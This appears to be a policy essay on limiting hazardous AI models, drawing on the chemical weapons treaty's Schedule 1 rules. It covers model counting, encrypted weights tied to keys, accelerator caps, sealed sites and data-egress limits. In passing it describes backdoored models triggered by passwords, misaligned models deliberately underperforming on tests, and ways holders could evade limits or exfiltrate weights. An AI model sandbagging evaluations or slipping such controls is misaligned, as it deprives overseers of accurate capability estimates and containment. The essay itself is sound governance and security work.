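| Allowance for the 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities | 24 | 0.03% |
| Withdrawn from stockpiles for permitted purposes | 2.913 | 0.004% |

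If the 193 States Parties each held a full tonne, their combined stock would be about 0.27% of the old arsenals. The limit does much less to prevent a small attack on civilians. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. To prevent such attacks, a state has to track and secure small amounts, and a one-tonne national limit doesn't help it do that.

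Weight is also a good measure because a state can't increase its stockpile quickly. To go from one tonne to 5,000, it needs thousands of tonnes of ingredients, corrosion-resistant equipment, trained staff and storage. Part VI slows this further by limiting the size of the vessels in which a state may make the agent. Other states therefore have time to notice the build-up. A state that stays within its allowance has almost no head start, since it has at most 0.02% of what it would need.

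Finally, using a chemical agent consumes it. An army that fires its shells has to make more, and a laboratory that tests masks has to replace the agent it sprays. Some agents also decay in storage. The size of a stock therefore limits how much harm its owner can do before having to produce more, and production gives inspectors another chance to see what the owner is doing.

### One copy of a model is enough

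Half a tonne of sarin is half as dangerous as a tonne, other things being equal, so negotiators can set the limit at any quantity. This reasoning doesn't apply to a file of model weights. Half of the file is usually not a working model, while the whole file gives its owner everything the model can do. A second copy on the same disk adds no capability.

The smallest workable allowance is one copy, which is also enough for an attack. If an AI agreement gave each of 193 states one copy of the same stripped model, each would have the whole capability, whereas the chemical allowance gives each state a tiny part of an arsenal.

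Copying a model requires no ingredients and little time. If the fictional institute's staff compress the 1.05 trillion parameters of their stripped model to 8 bits (one byte) each, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A line carrying 10 billion bits a second, a common speed inside a data centre, moves it in 14 minutes. The table gives the times for the institute's other files, assuming the line runs at full speed and carries nothing else.

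| File | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped model, two bytes per parameter | 2,100 GB | 4 h 40 min | 28 min |
| Stripped model, one byte per parameter | 1,050 GB | 2 h 20 min | 14 min |
| One misaligned variant, full copy | 16 GB | 2 min 8 s | 13 s |
| One misaligned variant, adapter only | 0.08 GB | 0.6 s | less than 0.1 s |

Recipients can also make more copies. If everyone who received the compressed model passed it on over a line of the same speed, the number of holders would double every 14 minutes and pass 193 after eight doublings, in just under two hours. No annual limit on acquisition could be enforced at that pace, because the breach would be over before anyone had checked a declaration. A site can slow the first copy by restricting how much data may leave it, but nobody can restrict a copy that is already outside in this way.

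A sender also keeps its own copy of a model after sending it elsewhere. Under the chemical rules, a transfer moves material from one stock to another, but every transfer of model weights is also production because it creates a new copy. The recipient can then make more copies without asking the original owner.

A limit on large training runs would miss most hazardous models, which are produced by light retraining, even though a large run is about as hard to hide as a nerve agent plant. Somebody has to make the first copy of a hazardous model, but anyone who obtains the finished file can skip even the retraining.

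Running a model also doesn't use it up. The institute can put a million questions to its stripped model and still have the same file, which will work as well in ten years as it does today. The institute never needs to restock, so an annual limit on acquisition would affect it only in the year it got the model. Inspectors would also lose a check they have with chemicals, where they can compare what a laboratory acquired with what it used and what is left. A model's accounts have no entry for use. They could have one for deletion, but deleting one copy doesn't show whether others exist.

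Limiting the number of stored copies would still reduce the risk of theft, because each extra location is another place to steal from. If each of three separate sites had a 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3%, and with ten sites it would be almost 10%. But a thief who took any one copy would have the whole model. The one-tonne limit, by contrast, does little to make theft less likely but caps how much anyone can steal.

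### How many models does the institute have?

Even if governments limited the number of models, they would have to agree on what counts as one model. A lawyer could defend any of the following seven ways of counting the institute's holdings.

| What counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Files hazardous on their own, if the variants are adapters | the stripped model | 1 |
| Base models | one large, one small | 2 |
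| Distinct hazardous models | 1 + 12 | 13 |
| Stored copies, each with two backups | 13 × 3 | 39 |
| Running instances of the stripped model | 64 ÷ 16 accelerators | 4 |
| Running instances of small variants, one per accelerator | 64 ÷ 1 | 64 |
| Most small variants whose weights fit in memory | 12,288 GB ÷ 16 GB | 768 |

The calculation for the stripped model allows 16 accelerators per instance, including working memory. The last row leaves out working memory, so its total is a ceiling that the institute could not reach in practice. Excluding that row, the totals for the same research programme still run from 1 to 64. Under a limit of ten, the institute could be well within the law or far outside it, depending on the counting method.

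The institute could also change most of these totals without changing what it can do. It could save its variants as adapters, which would reduce the number of files that are hazardous on their own from thirteen to one. Or it could train all twelve faults into a single model, with a different password to trigger each one. Hubinger and colleagues had already made a model behave well or badly depending on the year in the prompt, so this is plausible. The auditors would still have much the same twelve faults to find, but the institute would declare one misaligned model instead of twelve.

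The number of distinct models is at least stable enough to record, but the number of stored copies keeps changing. Backup software makes copies overnight, and a server may keep one on its own disk so that the model starts faster next time. Some storage systems instead detect identical files and physically keep only one. An honest administrator could therefore report three different totals in a week. A strict limit on copies would also push the institute to keep fewer backups, which does little for security if the same staff guard all of them.

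The number of running instances depends on how an instance is defined, though they seem easier to count because each takes up memory in a machine that somebody can find. One loaded copy can work on many requests at once. It can also serve several variants if the operator loads the small base model once and attaches a different adapter for each request. All twelve of the institute's misaligned variants could then answer auditors' questions with only one base model in memory. That could count as one running instance or twelve, whereas a chemist weighing a substance doesn't have to make such a choice.

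### Where scale still matters

Some kinds of harm do depend on how much a model runs. Suppose that a fraud campaign, which writes to each victim individually and replies to everyone who answers, takes one instance of the stripped model 10,000 hours, or about 417 days. The institute's four instances would need 104 days, and an operator with 400 would finish in a little over a day. For this kind of harm, the number of instances determines how much damage the owner can do before somebody responds, as tonnes of chemical agent do for an army.

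Accelerators are also expensive physical objects that are fairly easy to count, which makes a limit on running instances easier to enforce. The limit would help with the misaligned variants too. If one of them tried to attack other systems during an audit, the staff would much rather deal with one instance than with 64. An institute training auditors rarely needs dozens of copies of the same faulty model running at once, and a rule could reasonably require an explanation when it does.

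The limit would not help where a few good answers are enough. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen needs one instance for perhaps a few days, and a laboratory that kept to a limit of one instance could still provide it. The limit also would not bind someone who stole the weights. At one byte per parameter, the stripped model's weights would fit on six accelerators of the institute's type. The thief could run an instance by renting those six and two more for working memory.

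## Choosing what to count instead of mass

Mass is the wrong unit for software because one copy of a model gives its holder everything the model can do. The five plausible replacements are distinct models, stored copies, the accelerators that run them, measured capability, and people with access. For each, a drafter should ask whether two honest people would get the same count, whether an outsider can check it, whether a larger number means more possible harm, and how hard it is to cheat.

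The table gives short answers, with chemical mass for comparison. Stored copies take up two rows because encryption changes the answers.

| Unit | Agreed count? | Can an outsider check? | Tracks harm? | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of a chemical | Yes | Yes, by weighing | Yes, for use in war | High: needs a plant |
| Distinct models | Only with rules on variants | Partly | Poorly | Low: combine variants |
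| Stored copies, unencrypted | No | No | Only for theft | Almost nothing |
| Usable copies, controlled by keys | Yes, while everything stays encrypted | Partly, from key records | Only for theft | One decrypted copy |
| Accelerators | Yes | Yes, at declared sites | Yes, where harm needs volume | Moderate: rent others |
| Measured capability | Often disputed | Yes, with its own tests | Best of the five | Low: test badly |
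| People with access | Mostly | Partly | For leaks by insiders | Low: share an account |

### Distinct models

To count models, a regulator needs a rule for when a changed model becomes a new one. People who catalogue public models have already written such rules. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, treats a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, compressed or merged them. Using the same design or code isn't enough. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats an adapter as an independent item with its own version history, but a compressed model as a modified form of the original.

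These two rules would settle most of the fictional institute's case. Its twelve adapters count as twelve models even though they share a base, and the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of its stripped model count as one. The total is 13 however the staff save the files.

Merged models are harder to place. To merge two models of the same design, an engineer takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

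merged weight = (1 − λ) × weight in model A + λ × weight in model B

If a weight is 0.40 in model A and 0.20 in model B, and λ, B's share in the merge, is 0.25, the merged weight is 0.35. *CertClaim* (2026), which develops a way to check which model a coding service is really running, includes merges of the coding model Devstral with an earlier release, at λ values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. An engineer could also choose 0.11 or 0.12, so two models can produce as many merged models as anybody wants.

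Suppose the institute merged its stripped model with the ordinary model it came from. The result is the stripped model at λ = 0 and the ordinary one at λ = 1. The refusals probably come back somewhere in between, but only testing would show where. A workable rule is to treat every merge with a hazardous parent as hazardous until someone tests it, and to count all merges of the same parents as one entry.

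An outsider would have trouble checking the count. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, shows whether two files are identical, but it changes completely if a single byte does, so it can't identify closely related models. Comparing parts of the files can also mislead. The method in *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) works on compressed models, which store their weights as codes together with scale factors that multiply the codes. It produced four variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each for a different task. In the layers it adapted, only the scale factors differed from the base model's. A rival method changed 7.4 to 8.0% of the code bytes for each task. An inspector who compared only the codes would count the base model and its four variants as five models with the rival method, but as one with *Scale-QLoRA*.

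Fingerprinting methods try to recognise a model's relatives from how it processes text. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested one such method on fine-tuned, merged and compressed models, among others, and warns that its signals are statistical and that a wrong match could lead to unfounded legal accusations. A match would be a good reason to ask the institute a question, but it shouldn't count as proof of a violation on its own. Records of a model's parentage are also often missing outside well-run laboratories. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of public models name their parent.

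Even a perfect count of models would be a poor measure of danger, since one large stripped model is more worrying than a hundred small misaligned variants. A limit on the number of models would also encourage researchers to train many faults into one model. A register should record the number of distinct models, which would help others ask what each one is for, but there is no good reason to cap that number.

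### Stored copies and the keys that open them

The number of ordinary copies of a model changes too often to count. But an encrypted model is useless without its key, so a rule could ignore the files and count the chips that can decrypt them.

*Tessera* (2026) shows how this can work in a design for processors in devices outside data centres. Each chip contains a private key that no software can read. The developer encrypts the model with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key so that only one particular chip can recover it. The chip unlocks the model only for approved software. To let a second chip run the model, the developer has to encrypt the model key again for that chip.

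The number of prepared keys then limits the number of chips that can run the model, no matter how many encrypted files exist. If the institute kept a hundred encrypted backups of its stripped model but had prepared keys for only eight accelerators, the number the model needs at 8 bits per parameter, it would have only one usable copy.

Control of the model key matters because institute staff who can read it can prepare it for another eight accelerators without telling anyone. They should therefore create the key inside a tamper-resistant device that never reveals it and records each chip it is prepared for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes model locking, in which chips would encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body would control the keys. Several parties might have to agree before anyone could use a key. Many governments would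 refuse to give foreigners a veto over their own safety tests, but a national regulator independent of the institute could hold part of the key.

Some of the hardware exists. Data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100 have enclaves, protected areas that isolate a running model from the rest of the machine. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), keys built into the hardware encrypt whatever leaves the processor. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these enclaves did not yet support work spread over several accelerators, although NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would. This claim comes from an earlier paper and may be out of date, so the institute should check what its own chips can do. Even with that restriction, the institute could use enclaves for its small variants, which need one accelerator each, but not for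 the stripped model, which needs several.

Researchers disagree about how close the whole system is to working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate that model locking will take one to five years of research. In August 2026, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* still presented tying licensed weights to one device as a new idea, although *Tessera* had described something very similar in April. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that current hardware can protect weights. One of its examples is DistilLock, which keeps a model in an enclave on the user's device and sends most of the computation, in disguised form, to ordinary chips. This is encouraging for small models but weak evidence that the method would work for a model with a trillion parameters.

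A more basic limitation, which better hardware won't remove, is that keys count only the copies that stay encrypted. If somebody decrypts the weights elsewhere, or kept an unencrypted copy from before the system was in place, that copy can run on any suitable machine. The key records will still show eight accelerators, and the unencrypted copy will keep working even if the regulator withdraws every key it has issued.

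A model's weights could be stolen even if it runs in a secure enclave. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference covers only the protection of a model while it runs, and warns that insecure backups may defeat that protection. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) similarly points out that enclaves secure the place where a model runs but not the model file itself. Enclaves can also be breached, and Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on Intel's SGX, an earlier enclave for ordinary processors. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* proposes building a lock into the model, so that even on ordinary hardware it works properly only for a user who has a secret access key. This would hinder a thief who took only the weights, but not one who also took the key.

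Inspectors can't prove that no unencrypted copy exists. The best available evidence is a record that the weights have been encrypted since the institute made or received them. Staff can arrange this in advance for a new fine-tuned model, but it's too late if the institute has already kept its stripped model on an unencrypted disk for a year. Encryption also comes too late for a stripped model made from published weights, because anyone can download the original and remove the refusals again.

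Key control is still worth having. It makes a copied backup, the most common kind of stolen file, useless to the thief, and it settles the argument over how many backups count. It also lets a regulator check the maximum number of copies that can be used with the issued keys, though more copies may exist.

### Accelerators and what they can run

Accelerators are much harder to multiply than files, and their number limits how much a model can do at once.

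At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the stripped model takes up 1,050 gigabytes and needs eight of the institute's 192-gigabyte accelerators. Together they have 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves 486 gigabytes for working memory. With 64 accelerators, the institute can run eight instances.

Each instance can serve many sessions (separate conversations or tasks) at once. On the assumption that a long session needs 4 gigabytes of working memory, one instance has room for 121 long sessions and all eight have room for 968. Shorter sessions would need less memory, so more would fit.

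The number of instances also depends on how far the institute compresses the model.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | Accelerators per instance | Instances on 64 accelerators | Memory left for all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | 16 | 4 | 3,888 GB |
| 1 | 1,050 GB | 8 | 8 | 3,888 GB |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 4 | 16 | 3,888 GB |

Compressing the model from two bytes per parameter to half a byte raises the number of instances from four to sixteen but doesn't change the memory left for sessions. The institute would have to report four times as many instances, even though it could do only about the same number of tasks at once.

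An operator could also exploit a limit on instances by making each instance larger. Under a limit of one, the institute could spread a single 8-bit copy over all 64 accelerators. That would leave 11,238 gigabytes for sessions, enough for about 2,800, almost three times as many as with eight instances. The accelerators would probably reach their speed limit before they filled their memory, but the legal problem would remain. An instance can be almost any size, so a rule should limit the number of accelerators that may hold a hazardous model and let the operator decide how to divide them.

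The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It already counts accelerators. It would require states to put any cluster faster than 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. States would have to keep a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, so a state couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

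That draft measures speed because its main concern is training, but memory matters more for running a finished model. Eight accelerators, each up to twice as fast as an H100, would stay within its limit of 16. If each had 192 gigabytes of memory, they could run the institute's stripped model outside any monitored facility. A limit meant for hazardous models should cover memory as well as speed.

Outsiders can count the accelerators in a building fairly easily, but finding out what the chips are running is harder and requires inspection. Hidden stocks of chips are a bigger worry. Ansari considers a registry that tracks advanced chips from factory to disposal achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023. A registry would not stop an operator from renting accelerators abroad, or from splitting the work among several cloud companies so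 that none saw all of it.

Even where the count is reliable, the limit restrains only harm that needs volume, such as mass fraud.

### Measured capability

Capability comes closest to what people fear, but a treaty can't set a quota for it, because two copies of a model are no more capable than one and two weak models don't add up to a strong one. A treaty can therefore use capability only as a threshold for deciding which models get the strict limits.

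Whether a court could rely on such a threshold depends on the quality of the tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes evaluation as an immature science. Researchers don't yet know how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and slightly rewording a question can change the result a lot. The review also quotes a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute that evaluations can't act as a certificate of safety. Tests have become harder and more realistic since then, but a model's scores on the institute's own tests still vary with how much computing power the institute allows it.

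The two possible errors need different treatment. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model can answer every question in a biology exam and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Righetti therefore suggests tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would provide strong evidence, but it would be slow and raise safety problems of its own.

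A model's failure on a test suggests that it is safe only if the tester tried hard to make it succeed. A holder who wants to avoid the strict limits has a reason to ask badly worded questions and stop early. A misaligned research model may also do badly on purpose, if its makers trained it to hide what it can do. The treaty should therefore specify who runs the test, how much computing power they use, and whether they may fine-tune the model to get its best performance.

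A test result also applies only to the version tested. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares three families of fine-tuned models with the models they came from. In every case fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original training compute but could raise performance significantly, particularly on narrow tasks. An institute therefore can't rely on a model's old score after fine-tuning it.

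Because of these problems, most proposals use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so the choice of number depends a good deal on judgment. Miotti's draft treaty calls its compute thresholds imperfect proxies and would have states review them at least once a year, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

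Current evaluations can support a legal threshold if the law uses them only to classify models roughly and provisionally. A high score can put a model under the strict limits until the holder shows through independent tests that it doesn't belong there. A low score from an independent tester can justify lighter rules for a fixed period. Current tests aren't good enough to certify that a model is safe, or to support a finely graded scale on which, for example, a score of 61 brings twice the duties of 59.

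### People with access

A limit on people is easy to introduce, since a competent institute already keeps a list of who can use its systems. The agreement would need to separate those who can copy the weights or release keys from those who can only query the model. The first group can leak the whole model in an afternoon. Someone in the second group can misuse it only while their account works and the institute is recording what they do.

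The number of people who can copy the weights is a reasonably good measure of the risk of a leak. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the risk that year is about 1% with ten people and about 18% with two hundred. This assumes that people act independently, which may not be true if they work in the same office and share a grievance.

Counting people is hard because several can share one account, and a contractor who maintains the storage may be able to copy the file without appearing on the project's list. AI agents add a new difficulty, since one researcher can start a hundred of them, all using the stripped model under that researcher's name. The agreement should count the responsible human and rely on the limit on accelerators to restrict the agents.

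Limiting the number of people can't contain what they know. A RAND report on protecting AI companies' technical insights notes that weights can be kept on secured servers, while insights spread through documents, conversations and memory. Knowledge of how to remove a model's refusals spreads the same way, and much of it is already public. *If Anyone Builds It* would respond to a similar problem by monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on its restricted topics. Its annotations quote an estimate from an Amazon research head that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large budget to develop a leading model. Far more people can remove the refusals from an existing model, and tracking them all would be intrusive and probably useless. A limit on hazardous models doesn't require it.

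### How other regimes limit things that multiply

Negotiators have dealt with hazards that copy themselves before. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become more than a trillion in 20 hours if it has enough food, so a limit in grams on a living culture would be of little use by the next day.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without setting a numerical limit. A vaccine laboratory can justify a freezer of anthrax samples but would struggle to justify thousands of litres of dried spores. The test can't go out of date when someone finds a faster way to grow bacteria, and it lets a large vaccine maker hold more than a small university.

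The Biological Weapons Convention's rule on types of agents carries over well to AI, where it limits which safeguards an institute may remove. Its rule on quantities is much less useful. Large fermenters and bulk stocks can be a sign of an illegitimate purpose, but the only bulky equipment needed to run a model is accelerators, which are in ordinary use. The convention also has no inspectors, so each government judges whether its own activities are justified.

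The rules for smallpox limit where the live virus may be kept but set no limit on the number of vials. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories may now hold the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state centre near Novosibirsk. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show that its teams visited VECTOR in November 2025 and Atlanta the following spring. WHO (2026) found nothing at Atlanta that needed immediate correction.

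This arrangement has been stable. WHO's advisers saw no need for a third site and recommended that other laboratories learn to diagnose the disease without live virus (*Smallpox eradication*, 2016). In 2024 the World Health Assembly agreed to keep the stocks for research and to review them again by 2029 (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). The lesson for AI is that a few inspected sites can be easier to control than a quantity. Two sites worldwide would be too few, though, because many institutes need hazardous models and few governments would depend on a rival to lend them one.

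WHO also recommends that no laboratory outside the two sites hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. This is the nearest precedent for software because it limits how much of a sequence a laboratory may hold, regardless of the amount of material. An AI rule could similarly bar anyone outside a designated facility from holding more than a fifth of a stripped model's weights. Staff could then store backups in pieces at several sites, and a thief who robbed one site would not get a working model.

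The rule would fail if holders cooperated, because five holders, each with a different fifth of the file, would together have all of it. Giving the pieces separate keys or separate owners would make that harder. The rule would also miss adapters. An 80-megabyte adapter is about 0.5% of the combined size of a misaligned variant, and the other 99.5% may be free to download. To cover adapters, the rule would have to apply to the part that makes the model hazardous, however small its share of the total.

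Smallpox also shows that confinement becomes less effective when people can recreate what is confined. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) reports that laboratories had sequenced more than 45 smallpox genomes and that the sequence was public. Scientific advisers thought a skilled technician, or even undergraduates who worked with viruses, could rebuild the virus, so destroying the official stocks would no longer be irrevocable.

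The warning soon looked reasonable. According to Berger (2024), Canadian researchers told WHO in 2016 that they had made horsepox, a virus related to smallpox and then considered extinct, in six months for about $100,000. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) argued that this brought the return of smallpox a step closer.

Even so, someone with the smallpox sequence still has to buy DNA, assemble it and grow a virus, whereas someone with the weights already has the model. The two-site approach could work for a stripped model as long as the original weights stay secret. If the developer has published the original, confining one stripped version achieves very little.

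### A combination for the institute

None of the five units can replace the one-tonne limit alone. The agreement should define how to count each unit and leave the limits to individual permits, because chips and models change faster than treaties. The institute's permit could combine the units as follows, with illustrative numbers.

| Unit | Term of the permit |
|---|---|
| Distinct models | 13 on the register, with no cap |
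| Capability | Strict limits for the stripped model; lighter ones for the variants while independent tests show low capability |
| Usable copies | Stripped model encrypted, with keys for 16 named accelerators |
| Accelerators | 16 for the stripped model and 12 for the variants |
| People | Four who can release keys, always in pairs; 20 who can query the stripped model |

Sixteen accelerators are enough to run the stripped model at its full two bytes per parameter. Testers will sometimes need to run it this way in case compression has changed its behavior. At 8 bits per parameter, the same sixteen can run two instances, so staff can repeat one test while running another. Another twelve accelerators provide one for each misaligned variant. The remaining 36 are for ordinary work, and the institute would need written approval before loading a hazardous model on any of them.

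The permit still has some value if the institute is lying about its purpose. No matter how staff divide the 16 accelerators, they can fit at most about 500 long sessions of the 8-bit model on them, compared with about 2,800 on all 64. Anyone who copies the encrypted backups can't use them without a key, and two people would have to conspire to release one. But one dishonest tester with a session can still ask for help with a weapon. Only the rules on purpose, the filters left in place and the record of what people asked can do much to reduce that risk.

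A critic could say that these numbers do more harm than good. Once a permit allows 16 accelerators, a state that uses them to prepare an attack can point to its compliance, and other states will find it harder to object. The numbers also become outdated, because if developers learn to fit the same ability into a model half the size, the permitted capacity doubles without anyone breaking a rule. The burden falls on honest institutes, since a dishonest one can evade the limits with a single unencrypted copy and some rented chips. The regimes for germs and smallpox work without quantity limits, and on this view an AI agreement should too, focusing entirely on purpose, security and the number of sites.

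Most of this is right about models and copies, which is why the permit caps neither. It is less convincing about accelerators. If the permit allows 16 accelerators and inspectors find the stripped model loaded on 40, that is a violation, whatever the institute intended. Under a rule based only on justification, the institute would say that its tests had grown, and the argument could last for months. If negotiators will accept only one numerical limit, it should be on accelerators.

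## Designating a facility and limiting what it can do

Inspectors can count accelerators only at declared sites. Part VI makes inspection easier for chemicals by confining most production to one small site in each country. Most of the rules for that site have a workable equivalent for computing sites. AI sites also need rules that chemical sites don't, because a running model can act on its own.

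### The single small-scale facility

Under paragraph 8 of Part VI, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state that produces Schedule 1 chemicals must do so at a single small-scale facility that it has approved, though other sites may make smaller amounts. Paragraph 9 keeps the facility small by limiting its reaction vessels, the containers in which the chemicals react. No vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres.

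The state also can't set up production lines for continuous operation, in which ingredients flow in at one end while the product flows out at the other. Even a small vessel can produce a great deal this way if it runs for long enough. In batch production, workers fill a vessel, wait for the reaction, empty the vessel and start again, so the vessel's size limits how much each batch can yield. The volume limits would mean little without the ban on continuous lines.

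At least 180 days before operations begin, the state must give the OPCW the facility's precise location and a technical description, including an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. It must give the same notice of any planned change to these details. Inspectors check this information at the first inspection, including the sizes of the vessels.

### What the vessel rule limits

The vessel rule limits how fast a facility can produce, but it doesn't enforce the one-tonne limit by itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each litre of vessel yields 200 grams of agent per batch and a batch takes two days, including cleaning. With 500 litres, the facility would make 100 kilograms per batch and reach a tonne after ten batches, or 20 days. Over a full year, it would make about 18 tonnes without breaking the vessel rule.

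Inspectors therefore still have to compare what the facility made with what the state declared. But the vessel rule makes a secret build-up for war slow. At 18 tonnes a year, a state would need more than 270 years to make the 5,000 tonnes that each superpower agreed in 1990 to keep. To go faster, it would need larger vessels, more of them, or a second site.

An inspector can measure a vessel in an afternoon without relying on anyone's records, but establishing how much a facility made last year is harder. Rules for AI sites should likewise include some limits that inspectors can check by looking at the equipment.

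### Porton Down and the other declared sites

The UK's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down in southern England, home of the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), OPCW inspectors visited the facility in 2025 and left no issues unresolved. They also inspected a second facility at Porton Down, where the UK stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The two count separately despite sharing a site, so the designation covers a particular facility rather than the whole laboratory.

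Other UK sites besides Porton Down have Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025, 11 organisations had licences to work with them for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and two of those licences allowed production. The UK uses the licences partly to keep the national total of these chemicals below a tonne. The body that oversees the licences is in the energy department, while Porton Down is a defence laboratory. This separation is worth copying, since an AI institute shouldn't approve its own facility.

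At the end of 2024, the OPCW counted 28 declarable Schedule 1 facilities of all kinds in 24 states, including those other than single small-scale facilities. At least 20 of these states therefore had only one facility, and the other 169 States Parties had none, so the one-site rule places no burden on most states. The rule would be much more restrictive for AI, where several companies in one country may each hold models that a state would want to cover.

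### A sealed computing site

The table gives a possible counterpart for each feature of the chemical facility, using the fictional institute's permit for 28 accelerators.

| Chemical facility | Computing facility |
|---|---|
| Approved by the state | Approved by a regulator independent of the holder |
| One main site | One sealed area, with no connection to outside networks |
| At most 500 litres in larger vessels | 28 named accelerators |
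| No continuous production | Test runs with a fixed end, and a review before the next |
| Equipment list and diagrams | Serial numbers and a diagram of every connection |
| 180 days' notice | 180 days for a new site or connection, less for routine repairs |

The 100-litre limit on a single vessel has no useful counterpart, since a running instance can be almost any size.

The institute would put 28 of its accelerators in a locked room and keep the other 36 elsewhere, on a separate network. The room would also have to hold all stored copies of the hazardous models, including backups, unless staff had split the backups into unusable pieces. An inspector could then compare the serial numbers in the room with the list and trace each cable.

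*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a site of this kind in more detail. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. The site has an inner zone for the weights and the accelerators that run them, surrounded by a larger zone where researchers work. Neither zone connects to an outside network. The inner zone must lie within a single physical facility and accepts only software that staff have tested and signed. Two inner zones can't have a direct network link, so staff have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives.

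The ban on continuous production also suggests a rule for software. A chemical worker has to stop and empty the vessel after each batch, whereas an AI agent can work for days without anyone reading what it has done. A site rule could require each run of a hazardous model to end after a set time, such as 24 hours, and bar the next run until a person has reviewed the records. This would slow some long experiments, so the regulator could allow exceptions for them.

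A notice period of 180 days suits a new building, since Thiergart and colleagues say that construction and hardware purchases for the most secure sites need years of planning anyway, but it is too long for repairs. If an accelerator fails, the institute should be able to install another of the same type and record the new serial number that day. If staff find a security flaw, they should fix it first and notify the regulator afterwards, because a strict copy of the chemical rule would leave the flaw unfixed for six months.

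### A cap on outgoing data

Researchers need to get their results out of a sealed site, and any channel that carries results can also carry stolen weights. The site can limit this risk by capping how fast data can leave the zone that holds the weights. The cap should be built into the hardware, so that nobody can raise it by changing a setting.

The time a file needs to leave is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate. The 8-bit version of the institute's stripped model is 8.4 trillion bits, so at 1 Mbit/s (a million bits a second) it takes 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days, compared with 14 minutes over the data-centre line in the earlier example.

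| File | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 kbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped model, 1.05 TB | 97 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| One misaligned variant, 16 GB | 36 hours | 15 days | 148 days |
| One adapter, 100 MB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

The cap works well for the stripped model and badly for adapters. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that researchers need to send out. To make copying out a 100-megabyte adapter take 97 days, the cap would have to be about 95 bits a second, or roughly 12 characters of plain text, which two fast typists could fill. The institute has to protect its adapters in other ways, such as limiting who can reach them. It helps that the adapters belong to a small model and are worth little to a thief.

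A cap on the rate also isn't enough if nobody is watching. In a year, a 1 Mbit/s line can carry almost four terabytes, or nearly four copies of the stripped model. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the file to 525 gigabytes, which a thief could send in about 49 days. The permit should therefore also limit the total data that may leave in a year to below the size of the smallest usable version of the model. An allowance of 250 gigabytes would be less than half the size of the compressed file but still enough for about 40 billion words of plain text.

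RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights and found heated debate about how useful such caps are. Some thought rate limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

They may concern different kinds of site. The permit in the earlier example allows about 500 long sessions with the stripped model. If each session produces 200 characters a second, together they need 0.8 Mbit/s even without compression, which fits under a cap of 1 Mbit/s. A commercial service writing to a million people at once at the same speed needs 1,600 Mbit/s, and at that rate someone could copy out the whole model in about an hour and a half. A cap is therefore much more practical for a research site than for a company's public service.

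Researchers could lower the cap further by sending out less data. A program inside the site can grade the model's answers, so only the scores have to leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text usually compresses much better than weights do, which lets a site lower the cap without losing results. It also suggests that the most capable model give only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. The institute might use this for simple tests, but its staff would sometimes need to read exactly what the stripped model wrote.

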